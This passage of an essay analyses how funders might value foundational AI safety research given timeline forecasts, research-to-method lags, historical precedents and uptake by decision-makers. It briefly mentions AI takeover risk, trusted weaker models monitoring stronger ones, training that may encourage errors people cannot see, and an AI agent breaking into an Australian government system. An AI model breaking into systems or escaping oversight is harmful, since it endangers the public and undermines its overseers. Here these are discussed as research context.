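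Christiano and Lifland et al. also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If the chance of transformative AI before a project ends is 50% without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it until after the project ends, the overall chance falls to 40%. The project then keeps 60% of its expected value instead of 50%.

### Which milestone is the deadline?

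The forecasts are about different events, and people already disagree about whether some of them have happened. Ord mentions the argument, made in a February 2026 *Nature* article, that current AI should count as artificial general intelligence. He would set a slightly higher standard but agrees that the question is debatable.

A newer dispute is over whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its safety policy for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Anthropic meets the threshold if its AI systems are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. In a stock-market filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concludes that it already has. Even if she is right, the deadline may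 not have passed in Ord's sense, because one of his markers is a doubling of the rate of technological progress across the world, and AI research at a single company could double in speed long before that.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes several events people mean when they discuss timelines, including a new capability, an effect on the physical world and a visible takeover by AI. The closest to a deadline for safety research is its "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. That point could come well before most people notice any large change in their lives.

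Which milestone counts as the deadline for a grant depends on who needs the answer. If companies must have an alignment method before they hand AI research over to AI, the deadline is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027. If the method would still help afterwards, perhaps because AI systems could complete a half-finished theory, the deadline is later. The choice matters little if one expects the milestones to come within months of each other, but on a slower view like Erdil's, it could change the deadline by years.

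Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when AI takes longer. This is a sensible test for a funder's whole portfolio but too strict for a single grant. A five-year theory programme can be worth funding even if it would help little in the 2027 case, provided that other grants cover that case.

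### Leverage when AI comes early or late

How much effort to put into preparing for a scenario depends on its probability and on how much good each unit of effort would do in it. Ord recommends that governments, civil society and academics put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He suspects that AI safety professionals already do this and may have gone further, to betting on early arrival.

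Forethought's January 2026 research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives two reasons to think effort counts for more if AI comes soon. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each one adds more. The risk of AI takeover is also higher, partly because institutions will have had less time to react, so there is more risk for a good project to remove.

Forethought accepts both points but doubts that they settle the matter. It compares three scenarios, in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the later scenarios, money, staff and knowledge have longer to grow. The effective altruism community, which has funded much AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. Researchers would also understand the problem better and could spend the money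 more wisely. But governments and other funders would also have had longer to act, so one more project might add less.

The value of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. Two Forethought researchers each estimated this by multiplying four probabilities: that power does not become concentrated in fewer than 20 people, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that people with good enough values have influence, and that they avoid serious errors in developing those values and reconciling them with other people's. One researcher got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, while the other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The first researcher's figures are three to five times the second's, but both researchers ranked 2035 highest, about 30% to 50% above 2027.

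On these figures, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario, if the two scenarios are equally likely. For someone who thinks the 2027 scenario is twice as likely, a reduction of about 0.65 to 0.77 points in that scenario would do as much good.

The authors have little confidence in the ranking and write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. The results depend heavily on guesses about which country would lead and how likely its leaders would be to seize power. The estimates are useful mainly for showing that the value of a future without a takeover belongs in the calculation, and that plausible differences in that value are modest. A 50% adjustment won't change the mind of a funder who believes that early effort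 is ten times as effective.

Forethought's advice also depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may have the most leverage if AI comes soon, because skilled people would be scarce. Funders probably have more leverage if it comes closer to 2035, since tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two and new organisations take time to build. Forethought tentatively favours even longer timelines for people who want to improve the future in other ways, assuming that humans keep control.

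For a foundational grant, what the programme can finish matters more than general claims about leverage. A five-year programme that starts now will produce very little usable work by the end of 2027, however neglected the field or high the risk. If the deadline comes then, high leverage is a reason to fund work that people can use within months. It strengthens the case for foundational work only if partial results are useful by then, or if AI systems can quickly complete what the researchers have started.

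### When the date and the chance of success move together

A funder can overestimate a programme's chance of succeeding in time by checking only that it ends before the average date of transformative AI. Suppose that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2044, which makes the average date 2036. A programme that ends in 2032 would pass this check with four years to spare, even though there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives before it ends. If the programme's average chance of finding an answer by 2032 is 10%, the funder would conclude that it has a 10% chance of succeeding in time.

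The programme finishes too late in half of the cases. Multiplying its 10% chance of finding an answer by a survival weight of 50% gives 5%, which is right only if that chance is the same whether AI comes early or late. If the chance is 4% when AI comes early and 16% when it comes late, the average is still 10%. But only the late case counts, and half of 16% is 8%. If the two figures are reversed, the result is 2%. The programme's prospects can therefore differ fourfold even when the average date and the average chance of success are the same.

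In general, the chance of success in time is the product of the two averages plus the covariance, which is positive when research does better in scenarios with more time. Forethought gives several reasons to expect this. If each improvement in AI is hard to make, AI will probably arrive later and then advance more slowly. Slower progress gives researchers more warning. It also keeps the gap between weaker and stronger AI systems smaller, which helps safety methods that use weaker, trusted systems to monitor and train stronger ones.

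Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. If he is right, early arrival and a fast advance tend to come together, so a programme that needs several years would have less time before AI research is automated and less time afterwards.

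Other factors could make the problem easier if superintelligence arrives early. Forethought notes that current AI systems learn from human text and so acquire a good understanding of human values, which may make them unusually easy to align. Superintelligence that arrives soon is more likely to come from this kind of system than from a successor that is harder to align. If the problem is easier in early scenarios, an average that includes harder problems from later ones would understate the chance of solving it.

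The grant's contribution can also fall as the overall chance of success rises. In the example where the programme has a 16% chance of success in the late scenario, suppose that other researchers, with more money and time, would have found the answer before 2044 in three-quarters of the cases where the programme finds it. The grant then changes the outcome in 4% of late scenarios and 2% of all scenarios, although the programme succeeds in time in 8% of all scenarios.

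## The time from an insight to a usable method

A research programme can find its answer before transformative AI arrives and still be too late, because the idea makes AI systems safer only after engineers have turned it into a procedure, tried it on real systems and fixed what goes wrong. The time this takes largely determines *m* in the formula for a grant's worth, and officials and executives may then need more time to act on the method.

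### Two steps before one deadline

The time it takes to convert an insight into a usable method varies, so the insight's value falls gradually as the deadline approaches. If conversion always took exactly two years, the insight would keep its full value until two years before the deadline and have none after that. Suppose instead that conversion succeeds at a steady rate of 0.5 a year, so that the average wait is still two years. With τ years left, the chance of finishing in time is 1 − e^(−0.5τ), which is 86% with four years left, 39% with one year and 4% with one month.

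The insight takes time too. Suppose that insights arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year, an average wait of five years. If *a* is the rate of insight, *b* the rate of conversion and *T* the number of years until the deadline, the chance of completing both steps is

1 − (b × e^(−aT) − a × e^(−bT)) / (b − a).

| Years until the deadline | Chance of an insight | Chance of an insight and a usable method | Chance of conversion, given an insight in time |
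|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4% | 22% |
| 2 | 33% | 13% | 39% |
| 5 | 63% | 44% | 70% |
| 10 | 86% | 78% | 90% |

The last column is *m*. A funder who looked only at the chance of an insight would overestimate the chance of a usable method by about a tenth with ten years until the deadline, and by a factor of more than four with one year.

When the deadline is near, speeding up the conversion of insights into methods helps almost as much as speeding up discovery, even though discovery is the slower step. If the deadline is two years away, doubling the rate of insight raises the chance of a usable method from 13% to 22%, and doubling the rate of conversion raises it to 20%. If the deadline is five years away, the chance is 65% with double the rate of insight and 54% with double the rate of conversion. Someone who expects transformative AI soon therefore has a good reason to pay for engineers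 and test systems before the theorists have finished.

These rates assume that the researchers will eventually find a solution. In the running example from the box model, a $50 million grant has only a 5% chance of producing an insight within five years. If the deadline falls when the grant ends and conversion takes two years on average, the chance of a usable method is about 3.4%.

### When to leave the first idea, and when to return

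Time pressure also affects which kind of research is worth doing. In *On Risk and Time Pressure*, the economists Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider model a person who must solve a problem by a fixed date. At every moment she divides her effort between "doing", trying to make her first idea work, and "thinking", looking for an alternative. The first idea may be fundamentally flawed, so that no amount of effort will make it work. If it is sound, a solution arrives at a steady rate. Thinking is safer but slower, because it produces only progress that she must then turn into a solution.

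In AI safety, doing could stand for extending the training methods that companies already use, and thinking for foundational research.

In Carnehl and Schneider's illustrations, with time measured in years, the first idea has a 75% chance of being sound. If it is, solutions arrive at a rate of 0.75 a year. Thinking produces progress at a rate of 1 a year, and conversion succeeds at the same rate. After a year of unsuccessful doing, the solver's confidence in her first idea falls from 75% to 59%, and after two years to 40%.

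If there were no deadline, a solver who was optimistic enough would start by trying her first idea, because it might save her the trouble of searching. She would switch to thinking after repeated failure made her pessimistic, and would never switch back. If there were a deadline but effort were no burden, she would think first, because progress is most valuable early, and try her first idea when little time remained.

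A solver who faces both a deadline and a cost of effort may combine the two patterns. She tries her first idea, leaves it to look for an alternative, and returns to it near the end. Her confidence in the first idea doesn't change while she is thinking, because she learns nothing new about it. But finding an alternative becomes less valuable as the deadline approaches. With three months left, she would have only a 22% chance of converting an alternative into a solution, even if she found one immediately. At 75% confidence, working on her first idea would produce solutions at a rate of about 0.56 a year. Thinking would produce alternatives at a rate of 1 a year, each worth only about 0.22 of a solution. Carnehl and Schneider call this last attempt a "Hail Mary", after the desperate long pass at the end of an American football game. She doesn't go back to thinking afterwards because there is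 even less time to convert an alternative than when she stopped.

The table applies their formulas to these rates, assuming a year of effort costs a tenth of what a solution is worth. It shows the longest she would work on each stage without success.

| Deadline | First idea | Thinking | First idea again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | none | none |
| 3 years | none | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
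| 6 years | 0.3 years | 4.7 years | 1 year |

A researcher with six years can gamble on a quick success, but if she has only three, she starts thinking immediately because any delay would leave too little time to turn an insight into a usable method. A tighter deadline can therefore make her start thinking earlier, unless it is so tight that thinking is no longer worthwhile.

The early gamble explains what Thomas Eisenmann, who has written about why startups fail, calls a false start. The founder of the failed company Triangulate admitted that he had rushed to launch a product called Wings instead of finding out whether customers needed it. Carnehl and Schneider prove that leaving all the doing until the end raises the chance of solving the problem in time, if progress leads to a conversion stage like the one described here. Suppose the deadline is two years away. A solver who tries her first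 idea for six months, thinks for a year and then returns to the first idea has a 61% chance of success. If she thinks for the first year and tries the idea in the second, the chance is 64%. The false start saves her about three weeks of work on average, which may be worth it to her, but a funder who cares only about the result would prefer that she think first.

More confidence in the first idea can lower the overall chance of success, because the solver may put off thinking. In AI safety, a company fairly confident in its present alignment methods could leave foundational work until too late. Carnehl and Schneider suggest that investors can discourage false starts by setting a deadline earlier than the real one. But an earlier real deadline would simply remove time. In the table's examples, the chance of success is 98% with six years and 82% with three, even though only the solver with three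 years begins by thinking.

The model fits foundational research imperfectly. In the model, enough thinking always produces progress, but a foundational programme may never produce any. A funder can also pay some teams to think while others do, so the model is more useful for dividing a budget between the two activities than for choosing one.

Most importantly, the solver knows the date of the deadline. If the deadline were equally likely to fall at any moment, at a rate of 0.2 a year, an insight with an average conversion time of two years would have a 71% chance of becoming a method in time, whenever it arrived, so the passing of time would give no reason to abandon thinking. Carnehl and Schneider note that their pattern still holds for an uncertain deadline if the deadline becomes more likely as time passes. A funder should therefore move money out of foundational work when forecasts imply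 that the deadline is getting closer, not just because several years have passed without an answer.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

The two-step example treats conversion as a single stage. A real method may need a theory, a small experiment, a revised theory and then a larger experiment, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Ord calls this serial depth in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* and compares it to building a skyscraper, where each storey's structure must be in place before work on the next can begin.

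The number of steps that must be done in sequence matters most when time is short. Suppose two projects each take five years on average, one in a single step and the other in five successive steps that average one year each. The single-step project has a 33% chance of finishing within two years, because only one step has to go unusually fast. The five-step project has only a 5% chance, because several steps would have to. Within five years, the chances are 63% for the single-step project and 56% for the five-step project. Within ten years, the five-step project is more likely to finish, at 97% against 86%.

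Extra staff can shorten a step if they can divide the work, but they can't start a step whose inputs don't exist yet. Suppose a programme needs 20 researcher-years of work that people can share, plus three six-month experiments that have to run one after another. Ten researchers would finish in 3.5 years, 20 in 2.5 years and 40 in two years. No number of researchers could finish in less than 18 months.

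The box model counts only total effort, so it gives $50 million the same chance of success whether researchers spend it in one year or in five. If the work has many steps that must happen in order, researchers will achieve less with the money in one year, and a funder who waits until the deadline is close can't make up for the delay by spending faster.

Ord was less certain about serial depth than about any other effect he discussed. In the business examples he knew, the stages took a couple of years at most, and he thought that starting early also risked working on the wrong problem. He was writing in 2014, when the median date for roughly human-level AI in surveys of AI experts was 2040 or 2050. Two years was a small part of the time available then, but it would take up all the time left under the shortest forecasts of late 2026.

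### Weapons, inventions and the twenty-year window

Historical studies could in principle replace the invented conversion rate of 0.5 a year with a measured one. The US Defense Department made the largest early attempt because it wanted to know whether its research spending had paid off. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) covers 20 weapon systems and other items of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. Teams of scientists and engineers examined each one for technology that its predecessor had lacked, then used documents and interviews to trace that technology back to the people who first had the idea. They identified 710 research events, each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it.

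Basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years from conception to reach weapons development. Some research meant only to extend knowledge took 20 years or more. If turning an alignment insight into a usable method also took nine years on average, the chance of a usable method in the running example would fall from 3.4% to about 1.3%.

The project also found evidence that people predict conversion badly. Development of the Bullpup missile, the Lance missile and the C-141 aircraft began only after assurances that the necessary science and technology were already available, but the traces showed that they weren't. About 41% of the research events behind Lance took place after its development had started. According to the report, engineers extrapolate from experience, and they discover a need for new research when the extrapolation proves too optimistic. An alignment researcher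 who says that only engineering remains may be making the same mistake.

A tight schedule can push designers toward familiar technology, as it did with the first Polaris missile. Its designers settled the main technical questions only in April 1957, and the missile entered service in 1960. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, the schedule left no room for work with long lead times, so the designers used surprisingly little new technology. They adapted torpedo launching methods from before 1945 and shock absorption from the gear that stops aircraft on carriers. In Carnehl and Schneider's terms, they succeeded in this case even though they had time only for doing.

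According to an early version of the Hindsight findings, recent undirected research had contributed very little to the weapons. This alarmed supporters of basic science, and the National Science Foundation, which funds much of it, commissioned its own study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traces five innovations to their origins: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique for studying molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. All five originated in research without a practical mission. Such research made up about 70% of the events traced in the study, and about 70% of it had taken place at least 20 years before the innovation.

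The studies reached opposite conclusions largely because they chose different cases and dates. The Hindsight teams counted only work done since the Second World War, so their totals left out the physics of earlier decades. They also studied improved versions of existing equipment, for which much of the basic science was already complete. The TRACES researchers looked further back, chose newer kinds of product, and had more freedom in deciding which events counted as research without a mission. Each study addressed the question its sponsor cared about, and the final Hindsight report warns readers not to treat its findings as a verdict on fundamental science. It observes that people who knew nothing of the theory of electrons in solids could hardly have invented the transistor.

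The two results are compatible. Directed research may supply most of what goes into the next version of a technology, while the basic concepts come from much older work. If the concepts needed for AI safety don't exist yet, a foundational programme has to produce both the concepts and the directed research within the same few years.

A limited study window can also make conversion look much faster than it is, because it leaves out the slow cases. Suppose conversion takes 24 years on average and succeeds at a steady rate. A study that includes only cases completed within 20 years will find an average of less than nine years. The nine-year figure from Hindsight is therefore a poor basis for a forecast, though this example doesn't show that it is wrong by that much.

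### Lags in medicine

Medical researchers often say that evidence takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers and found that the agreement on this number was mostly accidental. Three sources arrived at 17 years by measuring different parts of the process. One added together lags from separate studies, and using the full range of one of those lags raised its upper estimate to 23 years. Only one study in the review followed research all the way to its use in practice.

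The length of the lag greatly affects the value of research even without a deadline. An earlier study that two of the three authors worked on estimated that British research on heart disease returned 9% a year in better health, assuming a lag of 17 years. The estimate rose to 13% with a lag of 10 years and fell to 6% with a lag of 25 years.

One of the longer estimates comes from a 2008 study by Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hard Road for Medical Treatments* (2008), the study covered 32 medical interventions from papers published between 1990 and 2004, each cited more than 1,000 times. The researchers traced each treatment or compound back to its first description. Morris and colleagues report that the median time from that description to the highly cited paper was 24 years, and that the middle half of the cases ranged from 14 to 44 years.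 Because the end point was a highly cited paper, some treatments may have reached patients earlier. Later research showed that 13 of the 32 did not work or worked less well than the first results had suggested.

All of these studies have selection bias because they start from successes. All 32 interventions had gone from a first description to a famous trial, and every event in the Hindsight files had ended up in a weapon. These samples can show how long conversion took when it happened, but not how often it happened.

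An earlier study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), avoided the problem by working forwards. It searched six leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983 and found 101 articles that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. About two decades later, 27 of the technologies had reached a published randomised trial, and 19 of those had at least one favourable result. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes the finding that five had led to licensed clinical use by 2003, and that only one of the five was in extensive use.

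About 5% of these findings therefore became licensed treatments within roughly 20 years, although all of them had been published in leading journals and described there as promising. The other 95% include ideas that were wrong and ideas that were only slow to develop. A funder of foundational research should allow for both, because a formula with a steady conversion rate assumes that every insight eventually becomes a method. If only half of promising insights can ever become methods, *m* is half of the figure in the earlier table.

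Medicine may be slower than AI safety because a drug has to pass safety tests in people and be approved by regulators, while a company can try a new training method on its own models in weeks. A closer precedent is the method of training language models on people's comparisons of their outputs. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential early version in 2017, using simulated robots and video games, and OpenAI made it central to a commercial language model about four and a half years later, in January 2022. If the average delay were that long, the chance of a usable method in the running example would be about 2.2%. But this is again a success chosen in hindsight, and one example can't establish a rate.

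### The bomb and the vaccine

The most encouraging precedents are two projects that turned science into a working product under extreme time pressure. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the nucleus had split. The United States tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, a little over six and a half years later.

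The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. Its leaders could not skip steps that would normally happen in sequence, but they overlapped them and funded several approaches at once. They built factories for different ways of enriching uranium while also producing plutonium, and they began construction before the research was complete. In 1944, measurements showed that the plutonium from their reactors would not work in the simple gun-type design planned for it. A small group had been studying a harder alternative, implosion, since the previous year. The laboratory at Los Alamos put most of its effort into implosion and had a working device about a year later. If nobody had studied implosion until the gun-type design failed, the plutonium bomb would probably have taken longer.

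Even so, the project missed one of its deadlines. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, and Germany surrendered ten weeks before the test. German physicists had begun their own programme in 1939 from the same discovery, but they never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. An estimate based only on the American project would put the time from the discovery of fission to a working bomb at less than seven years, and would leave out that one of the two countries that began in 1939 had failed by the end of the war.

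Most of the work of turning messenger RNA into a Covid-19 vaccine was done before the pandemic. Researchers showed in 1990 that messenger RNA injected into mice could make their cells produce a chosen protein. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that changing one of its building blocks prevented much of the harmful immune reaction to it. Other teams developed fat particles to carry RNA into cells, and work on earlier coronaviruses showed how to stabilise the protein that the vaccine needed. Chinese scientists released the genome of the new virus in January 2020, the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine in March, and Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December. This last stage took less than a year, but the whole conversion took 15 years, counted from Karikó and Weissman's result.

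In 2020, money shortened the steps that people could carry out in parallel. Governments paid for factories and doses before the trial results were in, and companies recruited tens of thousands of volunteers so that enough infections would occur for a quick comparison. Hiring more staff could not shorten the three weeks between the two Pfizer doses.

Vaccine research has had failures too. CureVac, a German company with long experience in messenger RNA, reported that its first Covid vaccine was only 48% effective and withdrew it from European review in 2021. In 1984, the US health secretary said she hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty years later, no regulator had licensed one, despite heavy spending.

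Urgency and money worked best where the earlier scientific steps were already complete, or where a project could test several designs at once. Foundational AI safety researchers are still working on those earlier steps, so a funder shouldn't assume that it can turn an insight into a usable method as fast as the vaccine makers did in 2020. The funder can shorten this time in advance by paying for test models, evaluation tools and engineers who work alongside the theorists. If this cut the average from four and a half years to two, the chance of a usable method in the running example would rise from 2.2% to 3.4%, without any improvement in the theory.

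## Getting a finding to decision-makers in time

A working method that arrives before the deadline achieves nothing until someone with authority over an AI system decides to use it. The chance of this is *u* in the formula for a grant's worth, and the earlier example with invented figures put it at 40%. For this to happen, researchers must write up the finding, and the right people must notice it, understand it, believe it, and still have a decision open that it could change. If these five steps are equally likely to succeed, each needs an 83% chance for *u* to be 40%. At 70% each, *u* falls to 17%.

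The time decision-makers need to adopt a method also leaves less time for the earlier stages. If an insight takes five years on average and a method takes two more, researchers have a 44% chance of producing a usable method within five years. If decision-makers then need a year to adopt it, the method has to be ready by the end of the fourth year, and the chance falls to 34%. When the deadline is only two years away, the same delay cuts the chance from 13% to 4%.

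### Where findings get stuck

A finding can be delayed before anyone outside the research team hears of it. Morris and colleagues cite a study of AIDS trials in which the median time from completing a trial to first submitting it to a journal was 1.4 years, and publication took another 0.8 years. They also cite a review in which trials with negative or null results took a little over a year longer to appear than trials with positive ones. AI researchers can post a paper online the day they finish it, so most of this delay doesn't apply to them. But they may well be reluctant to publish bad news too, particularly if they work for a company that sells the system in question.

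A published paper competes with everything else a busy official could read. A survey of the health literature, *Barriers and facilitators to uptake of systematic reviews by policy makers*, lists information overload as one reason officials don't know that a relevant review exists. Some officials who did find a review thought its language was inaccessible and its layout too dense.

A good explanation of a discovery may spread faster than the original paper. In one study that Morris and colleagues describe, papers that introduced new statistical techniques to medicine took four to six years to collect 25 citations, while an expository article could collect 500 in the same time.

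People can also notice a finding and take the wrong message from it. For example, Morris and colleagues criticised the figure of 17 years from research to practice, but according to *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, the figure has gained considerable traction since their review came out. More readers seem to have taken up the number in the review's title than the objection to it.

People's beliefs don't follow evidence closely. Doctors widely gave the drug lidocaine as a precaution after heart attacks for 25 years, although there was no evidence that it worked. Reviewers had good evidence for clot-dissolving drugs six years before they routinely recommended them.

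A finding may also reach decision-makers at the wrong time. A government that passed an AI law last year is unlikely to reopen it this year, and a company that has just spent heavily on training a model will be reluctant to start again. A finding can also arrive too early, because the people who read the paper may no longer be involved when the decision comes up.

### How much of the 17 years is uptake?

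Even if the figure of 17 years were sound, a funder couldn't use it to estimate *u*, because most versions of it include years of research and development that belong to *s* and *m*. The relevant part starts when good evidence is already public. Here the review by Morris and colleagues has a few usable numbers, mostly for the time between the publication of a study and its appearance in a clinical guideline:

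| Field | Typical lag | Range |
|---|---|---|
| British guidelines, various fields | 8 years | 0 to 49 years |
| Heart disease, Britain | 13 years | 9 to 14 years |
| Mental health, Britain | 9 years | 6 to 11 years |
| Treatment of heart attacks, United States | not given | 6 to 13 years |

Neglect explains only part of these lags. A guideline committee may cite an old paper as background or wait for several trials to agree, and some of that waiting protects patients. Guidelines are also a poor measure of when a treatment enters use, since doctors can adopt it before a guideline mentions it or ignore the guideline for years. Morris and colleagues suspect that studies miss the longest lags because citation indexes and people's memories don't reach back far enough, and that this limit could explain why different studies arrive at similar averages. A later study, *How long does biomedical research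 take*, criticizes researchers for paying little attention to where in the process the delays occur.

A lag of eight years would make *u* almost zero under any forecast of transformative AI by the early 2030s. But eight years is probably far longer than the lag for AI companies. Only a few companies train the most capable AI systems, and a few dozen people decide how they do it, whereas a new treatment has to reach thousands of doctors through committees. The lag for governments seems closer to the one in medicine. An AI agent broke into an Australian government system in June 2026, and although the prime minister became involved, the new safety legislation that the case encouraged was still planned for 2027.

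### What officials say and what they do

The largest body of evidence on uptake consists of officials' and researchers' accounts of what gets in the way. *A systematic review of barriers* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) collected 145 studies on how policymakers use evidence and counted the obstacles that each one reported. Poor access to research came up in 63 studies, unclear, irrelevant or unreliable findings in 54, and timing or the lack of an opportunity to use the evidence in 42. Fewer studies mentioned policymakers' weak research skills (26) or costs (25). Collaboration between researchers and policymakers was reported as helpful in 49 studies.

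Three in ten studies named timing as a barrier, but Oliver and colleagues counted mentions and had no way to weigh them, so the figure doesn't show how often bad timing keeps a finding from being used. Most of the studies relied on interviews or surveys, in which an official who ignored a report for political reasons may prefer to say that it was hard to find. Only 11 involved watching people at work, and academics wrote 137 of the 145. The answers were also suspiciously similar across rich and poor countries and across health and criminal justice, which Oliver and colleagues think could be because the studies used the same methods.

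*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to see the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they learned the results. They valued larger studies more, but on average they didn't care whether a study came from a rich country or a poor one. In the other, the researchers told randomly selected mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

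Hjort and colleagues conclude that governments may pass over good policies partly because they lack information. If so, informing them is well worth the money. In the earlier example with invented figures, raising *u* from 40% to 50% would add $30 million to the grant's expected worth, far more than a briefing programme would cost. But tax reminders are a very easy case, because they are cheap, the evidence for them is simple, and a mayor who sends them doesn't put the town at a disadvantage to its neighbours. An AI company that adopted a costly safety method might lose ground to its competitors, so learning about the method could influence its leaders much less.

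The American evidence is more discouraging. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran from 2015 to 2019 with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to government letters and messages. The researchers asked 67 city departments which changes they had kept, and found that the cities had adopted the changes from 27% of the trials. Poor access or irrelevance can't explain the low rate, because the cities had run the trials themselves, on their own residents.

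The strength of the evidence hardly predicted whether a city adopted a change. Cities adopted 25% of the changes that had seemed to make things worse, as Collins (2024) points out in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*. With only 73 trials, the study could have missed a moderate effect of good results on adoption, but it should have detected a strong one. The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had altered a message the city was already sending. If the trial required staff to send a new message, they usually stopped when it ended. Cost doesn't seem to explain this, because the same pattern held for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it to organisational inertia. They had also asked researchers and practitioners to predict the results, and both groups expected evidence to matter more than it did.

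The Brazilian and American results are reasonably consistent. The mayors acted on an idea that someone had brought to their attention, and the cities kept changes that were already part of their routine. Neither group waited for a stronger study. This evidence suggests that researchers who want an AI company to use their method would do better to build it into a training procedure or pre-release test the company already runs than to publish another confirmation that it works. AI companies rebuild their systems far more often than cities redesign their letters, so there are more opportunities to introduce a new method, but staff may also drop it at the next rebuild unless someone inside the company looks after it.

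### When a solved problem removes a reason to wait

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues that some findings make the outcome worse when decision-makers act on them. Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can readily see and understand it. They are unlikely to release an AI system, or let others release one, while such a problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well release the system or allow its release without a solution. Dai acknowledges that problems lie on a spectrum and treats them as two kinds for simplicity.

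If leaders delay the release only until the legible problems are solved, solving those problems brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the rest. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or negative expected value for reducing existential risk. By the same reasoning, making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for the solution.

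The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a company's next system will be ready in two years and has two safety problems, one legible and one obscure. Researchers must solve both before the release for things to go well. They will solve the legible problem in four years, or in two with extra money. They solve the obscure one at a rate of 0.2 a year, an average wait of five years. If the leaders are sure to wait until the legible problem is solved, then without the extra money they release the system in year four, with a 55% chance that researchers have solved the obscure problem too. With the extra money, they release it in year two and that chance is only 33%, so the funding makes a good outcome less likely.

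Several people who replied to Dai doubted that leaders would wait. One thought that competitive pressure would lead a company to release a system even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. Another recalled the old assurance that nobody would ever connect a powerful AI to the open internet. The table shows the chance of a good outcome in the example if the leaders might release the system in year two anyway.

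| Chance that leaders wait | No extra work | Legible problem solved by year two | Obscure problem made legible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | 33% | 100% |
| 80% | 44% | 33% | 80% |
| 40% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| 20% | 11% | 33% | 20% |

Solving the legible problem early does harm only if the chance that leaders will wait is above 60%. Below that, the main danger is that the company releases a system with a fault everyone knew about, and fixing the fault is worth the lost time. The last column assumes that leaders who wait for one problem to be solved will wait as long as it takes to solve both. This is optimistic because the obscure problem alone takes five years on average, and a company that would accept a two-year delay might not accept a longer one. Campaigners for a pause in AI development are in effect trying to raise the chance in the first column.

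Other replies accept that work on legible problems can do harm but explain it differently. One commenter worried less about false confidence than about methods that may solve a legible problem while making an illegible one worse. For instance, training a model on human approval might remove answers that people can see are bad but encourage errors they can't see. A funder who accepts this objection should look at how a project would solve its problem, whatever AI company leaders would do about it.

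Readers also asked for examples, which the essay lacks. Examples would help a funder decide which problems are illegible, since anyone can describe a neglected project that way. Dai later listed candidates in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, including the difficulty of winning an AI race while observing safety constraints, and the possibility that defensive technology won't help because attack will be so much easier than defence. After writing the list, Dai found it hard to believe that even the greatest plausible effort could make all of these problems clear to the people who matter, and suggested that future AI advisers might be able to do so.

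Another reader asked whether decision-makers should demand that a problem be legible before they take it into account. Dai answered that the most important illegible problem may be that leaders don't realise they shouldn't rely only on the problems they can see. This seems right, but it is hard to turn into advice. A leader who gave weight to every problem that some researcher called real but couldn't explain would never release anything. Leaders could more realistically decide in advance whose judgement they will trust on such problems.

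### A cryptographic weakness and a break-in

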